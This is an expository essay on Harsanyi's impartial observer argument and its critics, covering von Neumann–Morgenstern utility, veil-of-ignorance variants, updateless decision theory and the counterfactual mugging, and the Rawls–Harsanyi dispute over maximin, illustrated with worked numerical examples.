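# Harsanyi's impartial observer argument and the updateless veil of ignorance

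## Background: choosing without knowing who you will be

In 1953, the economist John Harsanyi put forward the impartial observer argument, which concerns whether you would serve other people's values because you might have held them yourself. He imagined someone who must rank ways of arranging a society and who has an equal chance of being any of its members. He argued that a rational person in that position would rank the arrangements by their members' average utility.

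A similar question comes up in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Some decision theorists hold that an agent should act on whichever plan looked best before it learned what situation it was in. They call such an agent updateless. If the agent judges plans from a point before it knew even what its own values would be, it seems to be in roughly the same position as Harsanyi's observer. It might then have a reason to promote values it does not hold.

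### Expected utility

Harsanyi and the updateless decision theorists both start from the standard account of choice under risk. Most choices are between lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with different probabilities. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rational agent, on this account, picks the lottery with the highest expected utility.

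John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive utility numbers from an agent's own choices between lotteries, and economists call the result von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) illustrate the method with fruit in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Suppose you like bananas best and coconuts least, with strawberries and apples in between. A banana is assigned utility 1 and a coconut utility 0. To find the utility of a strawberry, imagine trading it for a ticket that yields a banana with some probability and a coconut otherwise. If you don't care whether you trade when the probability of a banana is 60%, a strawberry has utility 0.6. Suppose the same method gives an apple utility 0.3.

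Now suppose a coin flip decides whether you get a strawberry or an apple. You regard the strawberry as equivalent to a 60% chance of a banana, and the apple as equivalent to a 30% chance of one. So the coin flip is equivalent to a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 45% chance of a banana, and its utility is 0.45. This is the average of the two fruits' utilities, which is the expected utility formula. The averaging comes from replacing each fruit with its equivalent chance of a banana and multiplying out the probabilities.

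The swapping requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries and that its preferences don't run in a circle. Its preferences must also be continuous, so that for any outcome between the best and the worst, the agent is indifferent between that outcome and some mixture of the two extremes. The remaining axiom, independence, justifies the swaps. It says that if the agent prefers one lottery to another, it still prefers it after the same chance of a third lottery is mixed into both. People who reject expected utility theory tend to reject independence.

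The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary, and it makes no difference to any decision. Multiply every utility by 10 and add 5:

| | Original scale | New scale (10 × old + 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 15 |
| Strawberry | 0.6 | 11 |
| Coconut | 0 | 5 |
| Coin flip between banana and coconut | 0.5 | 10 |

On both scales the strawberry beats the coin flip. Replacing any utility function U with aU + b, where a is positive, keeps the lotteries in the same order, because probabilities add up to one and so the expected value of aU + b is a times the expected value of U, plus b. Other transformations can change the order. If you cube the numbers for the fruit, the strawberry drops to 0.216 while the coin flip still averages 0.5, so the coin flip now has the higher expected utility even though you like it less. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and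 Uncertainty* that you could instead cube the utility of each lottery as a whole and still have them all in the right order. You would lose only the convenience that a lottery's utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities. So the fact that vNM utility makes the formula work does not establish that it measures how well off someone is.

Within one person's scale, the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful. In the example, the step from coconut to strawberry (0.6) is bigger than the step from strawberry to banana (0.4), and it stays bigger on the new scale (6 against 4). Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explained what such a comparison means in terms of behaviour. Here it means preferring a strawberry for sure to a coin flip between a banana and a coconut. There is no such test for comparing gaps between two people. Ann's and Bob's scales each have their own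 arbitrary unit, so learning that Ann gains 0.6 while Bob loses 0.4 is like learning that one of them gained 60 in one currency and the other lost 40 in another, with no exchange rate. Harsanyi was clear that nobody can add different people's utilities without first putting them into the same unit.

### The veil of ignorance

Several authors independently had the idea of choosing for a society without knowing your own place in it. Vickrey (1945), in *Measuring Marginal Utility By Reactions To Risk*, imagined someone deciding which of several economies to join, with an equal chance of ending up in each member's position. Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, used the same idea as an account of moral judgement in general. John Rawls gave the device its familiar name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where the parties choose principles of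 justice behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their class, talents and conceptions of the good. Unlike the two economists, Rawls held that the parties should not reason from probabilities of being this or that person.

The three veils hide different things. Vickrey's chooser doesn't know what income to expect but keeps his or her own tastes. A chooser who can't stand opera would therefore judge an opera lover's life, in a society that spends heavily on opera houses, to be expensive and boring. Harsanyi's observer also doesn't know what he or she will want, and has to judge each position by the tastes of the person who occupies it. Harsanyi made this change in a footnote to a 1955 paper, and Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, takes it as the real dividing line between Harsanyi and Vickrey.

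Mongin also identifies a step that the economists' versions share. Impartiality ordinarily means disregarding your own interests, and Vickrey and Harsanyi replaced disregarding them with not knowing them. This turned a question about ethics into a question about choice under risk, which they could analyze with expected utility theory.

### Harsanyi's two theorems

Harsanyi actually has two well-known arguments for adding up utilities, and they are easy to confuse because their conclusions look so alike.

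In the impartial observer argument, one person makes one choice between social arrangements without knowing who they will be. Each arrangement is a lottery whose outcomes are identities, such as being Ann or being Bob under that arrangement. The observer calculates the lottery's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. With n people and an equal chance of being each, everyone's utility gets the weight 1/n, provided that certain conditions on the observer's preferences hold.

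In the aggregation theorem, which Harsanyi published in 1955, nobody is in any doubt about who they are. Ann is Ann and Bob is Bob. The premises are that each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the vNM axioms, that society's ranking of lotteries satisfies them too, and that society goes along with the individuals whenever they are unanimous. From these it follows that social utility W is a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

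W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

It isn't obvious why unanimity should produce a sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk have a neat way of showing it. Suppose Ann and Bob both rank bananas top (utility 1) and coconuts bottom (utility 0), that Ann gives an apple 0.8, and that Bob gives a strawberry 0.6. Compare two ways of using a coin:

- Heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry. Tails, both get coconuts.
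- Heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut. Tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Under either scheme Ann has a 50% chance of an apple and otherwise gets a coconut, so she is indifferent between them. Bob is indifferent for the same reason, so by unanimity the two schemes are equally good for society. If the outcome where both get coconuts has social value 0, then the social value of "apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob" equals the value of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus the value of "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob". The social value is therefore the sum of a part for Ann and a part for Bob.

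(Someone who dislikes inequality may well balk at this point. The second scheme guarantees that one of the two ends up with a coconut while the other does not, and under the first they do well or badly together.)

With Bob's coconut held fixed, society has to follow Ann's preferences, so Ann's part is 0.8w, where w is the social value of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. Likewise, Bob's part is 0.6v, where v is the social value of giving Bob a banana and Ann a coconut. The total is 0.8w + 0.6v. If society assigns a value of 1 to the outcome where both get bananas, then w and v must add up to 1, but the premises don't constrain them any further. A society with w = 0.5 and v = 0.5 satisfies the premises, and so does one with w = 0.9 and v = 0.1, which would always give the last banana to Ann.

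Mongin and Pivato report that Harsanyi thought the aggregation theorem less informative about the nature of morality than the observer argument, but safer, because its assumptions are so weak. For anyone who wants to know how much each party should count, the observer argument looks more promising, because it derives each person's weight of 1/n from the observer's equal chance of being any of them. But Mongin and Pivato point out that this weight means nothing until someone has settled the scale of each person's utilities. Doubling all of Ann's utilities, for example, in effect doubles her weight.

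### Choosing a policy in advance

Harsanyi's observer is imaginary. Real people know who they are, so Ann can fairly ask why she should be bound now by the choice she would have made if she hadn't known whether she was Ann or Bob. Decision theorists have encountered a very similar question outside ethics.

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being that reliably predicts people's decisions and never lies, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega is asking you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 after tails. You knew nothing about this until now, and you will never meet Omega again. Do you pay the $100?

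| Policy | If heads | If tails | Expected value before the toss | Value once you know it was tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing. Once you learn that the coin landed tails, paying just costs you $100. The payoffs are the same in both calculations, but the probability of heads has fallen from one half to zero.

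Nesov designed the problem so that you learn about the game too late to commit yourself to paying. If you had known in advance, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if you refused, and anyone would then agree that you would lose less money by paying Omega. People's intuitions about whether to pay differ, and seem to depend on how the problem is described. According to LessWrong, the web forum where Nesov posted the problem, Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that most people would pay if Omega were a regular part of life and often made such offers.

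Under the two most common decision theories, you should refuse to pay. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it causes, and evidential decision theory by what you should expect given that you do it. By either standard, paying after tails just loses you $100. Yet followers of both theories would have agreed to pay if asked early enough, which for causal decision theorists means before Omega examined them to make its prediction. The entry on the subject at the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on AI safety, calls this dynamic inconsistency, meaning that the agent would commit to one choice beforehand but prefer another when the time comes.

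Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed the alternative that soon became known as updateless decision theory. After seeing tails, an updateless agent still gives the heads and tails branches their original weights and chooses the output that is best across both. In Dai's version of the mugging, the agent starts with $100 and cares only about money, so paying has an expected value of $5,050 and refusing has a value of $100. The difference is $4,950, as before, because the starting balance adds the same $100 to every outcome.

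Two terms need pinning down. A policy is a plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The prior is the set of probabilities the agent uses to judge policies, before it takes the relevant observations into account. An updateless agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility by its prior, and then does whatever that policy prescribes for the observation it has actually made. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the rule in symbols. The agent chooses the policy f that maximises

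EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where the sum runs over the possible histories E of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. The calculation contains no observation at all.

This is Dai's corrected version. In his first version, the agent used the prior to choose an action for its current observation, rather than a whole policy, and this could lead it to choose badly. Suppose someone flips a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers it $10 or $20, but pays only if the agent would have chosen the same amount had the coin landed the other way. If the agent thinks it would probably have chosen $10 in the other case, its best choice in this one is also $10, so it can end up choosing $10 however the coin lands. An agent that compares whole policies takes the $20, because always choosing $20 pays more than always choosing $10.

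The name "updateless" is a little misleading, since an updateless agent still responds to evidence. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls, where the agent has to give the probability of red before each draw and gets a higher score for better forecasts. The best policy is to state the proportion of the remaining balls that are red, which is one half at first and four ninths if the first ball was red. An ordinary Bayesian would give the same answers. The two kinds of agent act differently only when what the agent does in one situation affects the outcome in another, as it does with Omega.

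Whether an updateless agent should pay then depends on its prior. One reader replied to Nesov by imagining a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would refuse to pay Omega. If the prior probability is p of meeting this second predictor and 1 − p of meeting Omega, then paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is therefore the better policy only if p is below about one third. An updateless agent with a higher p would refuse to pay, and it would be just as consistent.

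Suppose the coin had decided what the agent values, not just which side of a bet it is on. The agent cares about one thing, but would have cared about another if the coin had landed the other way. Under its prior, both sets of values were possible, much as Harsanyi's observer could turn out to be either Ann or Bob. Does this give the agent, which now knows what it wants, a reason to serve a compromise between the two? If so, how much weight should each set of values get?

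## Deriving the average rule from an equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's original statement of the observer argument is two pages long and contains no symbols. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that it was his first publication, and he was still restating the argument in 1992. The versions differ in what the observer doesn't know, and even the most formal version leaves out a premise that the conclusion needs.

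The 1953 paper is about the distribution of income. To separate moral judgements about incomes from selfish ones, Harsanyi proposed that a moral judgement is the preference someone would have in "complete ignorance of what his own position" would be. He added that a person would be in this state if he had an equal chance of getting each position, from the first to the last.

Harsanyi first replaces impartiality with ignorance, then replaces ignorance with equal probabilities. Mongin points out that the second step uses the principle of insufficient reason, a rule associated with Pierre-Simon Laplace, under which you treat possibilities as equally likely when you have no information about which is true. Harsanyi gave no further defence of the step, and Vickrey, who had used equal chances eight years earlier, gave none at all.

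*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi 1955) was almost as brief about the observer, but added the footnote about tastes. Harsanyi first put the argument into symbols in his 1977 book, *Rational Behavior and Bargaining Equilibrium in Games and Social Situations*. By then the observer ranked social states in general, which could be legal systems or public holidays as well as lists of incomes. Harsanyi had also started to call the observer "sympathetic but impartial", a phrase he connected with Adam Smith.

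### An observer who keeps their own tastes

Vickrey's version is the simpler one to write down. Let x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) be a list of the incomes in a society of n people. Someone who has an equal chance of landing in each position faces a lottery that pays x₁ with probability 1/n, x₂ with probability 1/n, and so on. If person i has the vNM utility function uᵢ for income, then i should value the society at

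Wᵢ(x) = (1/n) [uᵢ(x₁) + uᵢ(x₂) + … + uᵢ(xₙ)]

Person i evaluates everybody's income with his or her own utility function, uᵢ, which appears in every term, so this is not average utility despite its similar form. A different person would use a different function.

Suppose Ann and Bob are choosing between two societies with two members each. In the unequal society one member earns $100,000 and the other earns nothing, while in the equal society both earn $36,000. Ann doesn't mind risk, and her utility is her income in thousands. Bob is cautious, and his utility is the square root of his income in thousands.

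| | Unequal society (100 and 0) | Equal society (36 and 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's expected utility | ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50 | 36 |
| Bob's expected utility | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 | 6 |

Ann picks the unequal society and Bob picks the equal one. Neither knows which position they would get, and both assign each position an equal chance. The veil has therefore removed every difference between them except their attitudes to risk, which is enough to make them disagree. For this reason, Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, writes Vickrey's social welfare function with a subscript for the person choosing.

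To get one ranking for everybody, Mongin has to add the premise that all members of society have identical vNM preferences over incomes. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik had already objected to this in 1968, and it is hard to see why everyone should have the same attitude to risk. Mongin suspects that the standard economic case helped to hide the problem. In that case, a fixed sum is divided and each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so an equal split gives the highest average utility no matter whose utility curve is used. In the example, the two societies have different total incomes, so the choice of curve does matter.

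Mongin also has a more basic objection to Vickrey's chooser, who judges every position by their own tastes. He argues that even if the chooser doesn't know which position they will occupy, their judgement depends too much on their own perspective to count as moral.

### Wine or bread for everyone

Suppose Ann and Bob must both get the same good, either wine or bread. Ann's utility is 4 for wine and 1 for bread. Bob's is 0 for wine and 2 for bread. Assume for now that these numbers are on a common scale.

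| | Being Ann | Being Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine for everyone | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bread for everyone | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

Harsanyi's observer has an equal chance of being Ann, with her taste for wine, or Bob, with his dislike of it. The observer prefers wine, by 2 to 1.5.

An observer who keeps Bob's tastes values wine at 0 and bread at 2 in either position, and so asks for bread. An observer who keeps Ann's tastes values wine at 4 and bread at 1, and so asks for wine. Ann and Bob disagree behind Vickrey's veil just as they did without it, because everyone gets the same good, and someone who keeps their own tastes already knows what they will get and how much they will like it.

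vNM utilities normally can't be compared between people, but Harsanyi's observer puts them on a common scale by choosing between lotteries over positions. Being Bob with bread has a utility of 2, halfway between the 0 for being Bob with wine and the 4 for being Ann with wine. This means the observer is indifferent between becoming Bob with bread for certain and tossing a fair coin to become either Ann with wine or Bob with wine. The utilities for fruit came from the same method, with lotteries over bananas and coconuts instead of positions.

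### Preferences about being other people

An extended preference is a ranking of situations of the form "being person i in state x", such as being Ann with wine or being Bob with bread. Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, call these situations social stations. Economists write them as pairs, (x, i).

The difficulty of the observer's task depends on what "being Ann" includes. If it means only having Ann's income, nearly anyone can rank the alternatives. Harsanyi needs it to include Ann's tastes and convictions, which makes the ranking much harder. Mongin discusses Amartya Sen's example of a devout Muslim, a devout Hindu, and two states, one in which everyone eats pork and one in which everyone eats beef. If being someone includes having their convictions, the observer has to decide whether it is worse to be a believing Hindu who eats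 beef or a believing Muslim who eats pork.

Mongin and Pivato doubt that human empathy extends this far. Alice can imagine part of what it was like to have Cleopatra's or Shakespeare's desires, but presumably not all of it, and the part she can imagine may differ between the two. Mongin and Pivato also raise a worry about personal identity, since it is unclear who is making the judgement once the observer has set aside all of their own preferences.

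Harsanyi's mature version avoids some of this by treating preferences as effects. He takes (x, i) to mean living in state x under the influence of whatever causes give person i his or her preferences. The observer needs only to know that certain causes, such as an upbringing among winegrowers, would make a person enjoy wine, and to work out what life would be like under those causes. This doesn't require turning into Ann. Mongin thinks this lets Harsanyi avoid the metaphysics of identity, because the preferences remain the observer's own. Mongin and Pivato later judged that no solution to the identity problem had yet won general acceptance.

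### The premises

In Mongin's reconstruction each member of society has three rankings. Ann's actual preferences are over social states, as she finds them in her own life. Her extended preferences are over positions, and over lotteries between positions. Her moral preferences are again over social states, but they express her impartial judgement. Any member of society can act as an observer, so there are as many observers as people. Four premises connect the rankings:

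1. *vNM rationality.* Each observer's extended preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. *Equal chance.* An observer morally prefers state x to state y exactly when they would prefer an equal chance of being each person in x to an equal chance of being each person in y.
3. *Consideration of others.* When an observer compares two states from the position of one person, they rank them as that person does. Ann prefers wine to bread, so every observer prefers being Ann with wine to being Ann with bread.
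4. *Uniform extended preferences.* All observers have the same extended preferences.

Harsanyi called the third premise the principle of acceptance. Like the unanimity condition in the aggregation theorem, it is motivated by the idea that a person's own preferences should decide matters that concern only that person. Mongin points out that it is a moral stipulation and can't be deduced from what extended preferences are. An observer who thought that Ann's love of wine was ruining her life could fully understand that love and still prefer to be Ann with bread. This observer would violate the premise without contradicting themselves.

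The third premise covers only comparisons within one life, so the observer's extended preferences must determine whether it is better to be Ann with bread or Bob with bread.

### The derivation

Let vₖ(x, i) be the utility that observer k assigns to being person i in state x, and let Lₓ be the lottery that gives k an equal chance of being each of the n people in x. The proof below is Mongin's, rearranged so that uniformity comes last.

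1. By vNM rationality, the utility of any lottery over positions is the expected value of vₖ. Since Lₓ gives each position a probability of 1/n, its utility is

   vₖ(Lₓ) = (1/n) [vₖ(x, 1) + vₖ(x, 2) + … + vₖ(x, n)]

2. By equal chance, observer k morally prefers x to y exactly when vₖ(Lₓ) is greater than vₖ(Lᵧ). So vₖ(Lₓ) can serve as a measure of how good k judges state x to be. Call it Vₖ(x):

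   Vₖ(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ vₖ(x, i)

3. By consideration of others, vₖ(x, i) is greater than vₖ(y, i) exactly when person i prefers x to y. With i held fixed, then, vₖ(x, i) is a utility function for i's own preferences, and we can rename it uₖᵢ(x):

   Vₖ(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ uₖᵢ(x)

4. By uniformity, every observer has the same extended preferences, so a single function v will do for all of them. The subscript k drops out:

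   V(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ(x)

This is the average rule. For wine it gives ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, and for bread ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5.

The algebra is trivial, so anyone who disputes the conclusion must dispute a premise. The sum comes entirely from line 1, so a person who rejects expected utility theory can reject the argument at that step. The weights of 1/n come from the equal chances. Consideration of others makes the utilities in the sum depend on what Ann and Bob want. Without it, an observer could average utilities that match nobody's preferences in the society.

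In this form the result covers only states that are certain to come about, such as wine for everyone. Most policies have uncertain effects, and Mongin and Pivato give a version that covers these too. They assume that the individuals also have vNM preferences over risky policies and that the observer respects those preferences. Each uᵢ is then a vNM utility function for person i, and the average rule also ranks risky policies. It is a separate question whether such a function measures how well off a person is, and Blackorby and colleagues deny that the equal-chance argument is a complete case for utilitarianism.

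The argument so far applies equally to average and total utility, because with a fixed number of people the total is the average multiplied by n, and the two rank all states alike. They can rank states differently when a policy affects how many people there will be. For this case, Hammond includes everyone who might ever exist, gives the observer an equal chance of being each of them, and assigns a utility of zero to never being born. Suppose there are ten possible people. A state in which four of them exist with utility 5 each gets (4 × 5)/10 = 2, and a state in which two of them exist with utility 8 each gets (2 × 8)/10 = 1.6. The larger population ranks higher although its members are worse off on average, because dividing by ten in every state ranks states by total utility. So an equal chance of being anyone leads to the average rule only if "anyone" means the people who actually exist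 in each state.

### When observers disagree

Harsanyi did not list uniformity among his premises. Mongin shows that the other three are not sufficient without it, though Harsanyi's 1977 exposition might lead a reader to think they are. Without uniformity, the proof stops at line 3, where each observer has their own formula. Mongin calls this result the "Many Impartial Observers" theorem.

For a single observer, line 3 is already an equally weighted average of everyone's utilities. Someone who only wants to know what they would choose behind the veil can stop there. A problem arises when two people want to know what their society should do.

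Two observers rank the four positions in the same order, from best to worst: being Ann with wine, Bob with bread, Ann with bread, and Bob with wine. The second observer is more cautious than the first.

| | Ann with wine | Bob with bread | Ann with bread | Bob with wine | Average for wine | Average for bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First observer | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Cautious observer | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |

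If everyone gets wine, an observer has an even chance of being in the best position or the worst. If everyone gets bread, the observer has an even chance of being in either of the two middle positions. The cautious observer chooses bread because it is the safer lottery, while the first observer chooses wine. Both use equal chances, obey the vNM axioms, and respect Ann's preference for wine and Bob's for bread. Requiring them to also respect Ann's and Bob's own choices between lotteries would not rule out either observer. With only two goods, any numbers that put Ann's wine above her bread will represent all of her choices, since she always wants the highest possible chance of wine.

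Pattanaik had seen this difficulty. As Mongin and Pivato put it, applying the vNM axioms to the observer builds in an attitude to risk, and attitudes to risk are subjective. Harsanyi's observers therefore disagree about lives in the same way that Vickrey's choosers disagree about incomes.

Hammond reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, and calls Harsanyi's claim that the observers agree "spurious observer independence". Ann's and Bob's own choices don't fix the unit of each scale, so one observer can double Bob's numbers and still describe his preferences correctly. This raises the average for bread to (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 and reverses the result. An observer can even make Ann a dictator by multiplying everyone else's numbers by a small enough factor.

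Observers may also disagree about which lives are better, even where no risk is involved. Mongin adapts La Fontaine's fable of a rich, anxious banker and a poor, cheerful shoemaker so that the banker would rather be poor and lighthearted, and the shoemaker would rather be rich and worried. The idea of an extended preference allows them to disagree even if each fully understands both lives, including what it is like to have the other man's temperament.

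Harsanyi replied that basic psychological laws determine how much utility a person gets from particular circumstances, given the causes that shaped that person's preferences. These laws are the same for everyone, so the function that connects circumstances and causes to utility must be too. Observers would then disagree only because psychology is still primitive.

Mongin grants, for the sake of argument, that such laws exist and that every observer knows them. The banker and the shoemaker could then make the same predictions. They might agree, for example, that the shoemaker's life satisfies the shoemaker's preferences better than the banker's life satisfies the banker's. But the shoemaker can accept that prediction and still want to be the banker. Harsanyi showed at most that observers would agree about amounts of utility, but the proof requires them to have the same preferences.

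This objection seems right. You could answer it by requiring every observer to prefer whichever position contains more satisfaction, but that would add a substantial ethical premise that is already close to utilitarianism.

The observers could instead compare well-being directly, without using preferences. "Ann with wine is better off than Bob with bread" might be an objective fact, in which case well-informed observers would agree about it. Mongin considers this a more promising route to agreement. However, the vNM theorem applies to preferences, and this approach no longer has any extended preferences, so someone would have to argue separately that an observer ought to rank states by expected well-being. Mongin advises people who find this objective view attractive to argue for their ethics directly, without the observer.

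Pattanaik suggested accepting that the observers disagree and using Harsanyi's other result, the aggregation theorem, to combine their moral rankings. If the cautious observer and the first observer count equally, wine scores (2 + 2)/2 = 2 and bread scores (1.5 + 2.5)/2 = 2, so society is indifferent between them. Mongin is not persuaded, because the theorem depends on deferring to people when they are unanimous, and it is less obvious that society should defer to unanimous moral judgements than to people's unanimous wishes about their own lives. The theorem also fails if the observers assign different probabilities to being each person. Finally, the suggestion leaves open how much weight each observer should have, which is the kind of question the veil was supposed to settle.

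### Not knowing and treating equally

Mongin and Pivato explain the appeal of the veil with the case of a poor person who recommends a distribution of income that heavily favours the poor. Nobody else can tell whether this person is sincerely trying to be fair or acting out of self-interest. If the person didn't know whether they were poor, or anything else about themselves that might bias them, we could call the recommendation impartial whether or not they were trying to be fair.

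The observer is impartial in the sense of not knowing who they will be. In ordinary speech, being impartial more often means treating people equally, and Mongin argues that discussions of Harsanyi tend to conflate the two. Either is possible without the other. A mother who knows which child is hers can still give every child at the party the same slice of cake. And an observer who doesn't know whether they will be Ann or Bob, but thinks Bob three times as likely, will give Bob's utility three times the weight of Ann's.

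There are two quite different reasons to accept the equal chance premise. One is that everyone deserves equal consideration. In that case, the argument assumes the equal weights in its conclusion from the start. Since the vNM axioms already supply the sum, Mongin thinks this kind of argument hardly sounds like an argument for utilitarianism at all. The other reason is that equal probabilities are the correct response to complete ignorance. The argument then derives an ethical conclusion from non-ethical premises, but it relies on Laplace's principle, which many people who otherwise reason with probabilities reject.

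Harsanyi had the second kind of argument in mind. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, highlights his 1955 claim that the average rule follows "without any additional ethical postulates". The post notes that he could easily have added an assumption that everyone is equal, but didn't think he needed one. Mongin also prefers this reading because it requires the argument to prove more, but he finds that the argument falls short. If an observer has to justify equal chances as a response to ignorance, they may reasonably use other probabilities instead, and the weights will usually be unequal.

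Mongin concludes that the impartial observer theorem cannot fully derive utilitarianism from impartiality, even for someone who accepts expected utility theory. He believes that a weaker result survives, in which each observer ranks social states by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, but the weights and the scales of the utilities can vary between observers. This still constrains observers, because in Mongin's version every weight has to be positive. If Ann and Bob both preferred wine, every observer would have to choose wine, so observers can disagree only when one person's gain is another person's loss.

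## Choosing a rule for risk behind the veil

Harsanyi's observer maximises expected utility and has an equal chance of being each person, so the observer ranks arrangements by their average utility. An observer with the same chances but a different rule for risk can rank the same arrangements differently. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara have to choose between arrangement A, which gives them utilities of 9, 4 and 2 on a common scale, and arrangement B, which gives them 5, 5 and 4. The observer has a one-third chance of being each of them.

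| Observer's rule | Arrangement A (9, 4, 2) | Arrangement B (5, 5, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | (9 + 4 + 2)/3 = 5 | (5 + 5 + 4)/3 = 4.67 | A |
| Maximin (judge by the worst position) | 2 | 4 | B |
| Sum of square roots | 3 + 2 + 1.414 = 6.41 | 2.236 + 2.236 + 2 = 6.47 | B |
| Risk-weighted expected utility, r(p) = p² | 2 + (2/3)² × 2 + (1/3)² × 5 = 3.44 | 4 + (2/3)² × 1 = 4.44 | B |

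The risk-weighted rule is the least familiar of the four. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, explains it by breaking a lottery into successive gains. Under A, the observer is sure of at least 2. There is a two-thirds chance of getting at least 2 more, by being Ann or Bob, and a one-third chance of another 5 on top of that, by being Ann. If you multiply each gain by its probability, you get 2 + 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 5 = 5, the ordinary expected utility. Buchak first puts each probability through a risk function r. Here r squares it, so the two-thirds chance counts as four ninths and the one-third chance as one ninth. In general, with utilities ranked from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ,

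REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

where pₖ is the probability of getting at least uₖ.

Total utility is 15 in A and 14 in B, so an observer who picks B accepts a lower total to make the worst position better. Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about whether a rational person would do that.

### Rawls's case for maximin

Rawls called the choice behind his veil the original position. If the parties there use maximin, they judge every set of institutions by how its worst-off members do, and Rawls called the resulting standard the difference principle. He thought maximin was sensible under three conditions: the parties have no basis for assigning probabilities to the positions they might occupy, they care little about gains above the level maximin guarantees, and the alternatives could leave them far below that level.

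Rawls also considered what people could accept once the veil is lifted. Under A, Cara has to accept 2 instead of 4 so that Ann, who is already better off, can have 9 instead of 5. Rawls considered this an extreme psychological demand. Under B, Ann has to accept 5 instead of 9 for Cara's sake, but he thought this easier because Ann is still better off than Cara.

Rawls never meant maximin to be a general theory of rational choice. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025) point out in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance* that he treated it as a rule of thumb for particular conditions, and that he acknowledged an expected utility calculation with equal chances might give the same answer under those conditions. The choice between A and B doesn't meet them. If the numbers are right, moving from 4 up to 9 matters two and a half times as much to the observer as moving from 4 down to 2.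 An observer who cared little about anything above 4 would assign utilities of perhaps 4.5 to Ann's position in A and 4.2 to Ann's and Bob's in B. The averages would then be 3.5 for A and 4.13 for B, so maximizing expected utility would also lead to B.

### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, asks you to imagine living in New York with two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago that you can take only if you fly there. The worst outcome of flying is dying in a crash, so maximin requires you to take the tedious job, however safe flying is. Suppose dying has utility 0, the tedious job 0.9 and the excellent one 1. An expected utility maximiser takes the flight as long as the chance of a crash is below 10%.

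Harsanyi also denied that anyone can avoid using probabilities. In his example, you can choose between getting $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election and getting $100 if the candidate loses. It would be silly to refuse both. If you choose the first bet, you act as if the candidate has at least an even chance of winning, and if you choose the second, you act as if the chance is at most even. He argued that people who use maximin in the original position similarly act as if they were nearly certain to end up worst off, and he saw no justification for that.

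The flight example is a weak objection to Rawls, who would not have used maximin there. Harsanyi's medical example is more relevant because it concerns the difference principle itself. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one of them. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. Under the difference principle, the drug goes to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although it would help the other patient far more.

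Rawls answered in 1974 that "maximin is a macro not a micro principle", meant for a society's basic institutions and not for a doctor's decisions. Harsanyi replied that a country also has to decide whether its medical budget should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, a decision that affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked how many people a decision must affect before different moral principles apply. Rawls treated basic institutions separately because they influence people's whole lives, but the medical budget can also influence patients' whole lives.

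Harsanyi did find a use for maximin as an approximation. In a study of income tax, for example, it lets economists avoid detailed comparisons of different people's utilities.

### The continuity axiom

Harsanyi's main theoretical complaint was that maximin violates continuity, one of the vNM axioms. In the Chicago case, continuity implies that you would accept the flight if the chance of a crash were small enough. Someone who uses maximin would refuse the flight however small the chance of a crash. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, argues that the fundamental disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi is over this seemingly innocuous axiom, and that a defender of Rawls should reject it.

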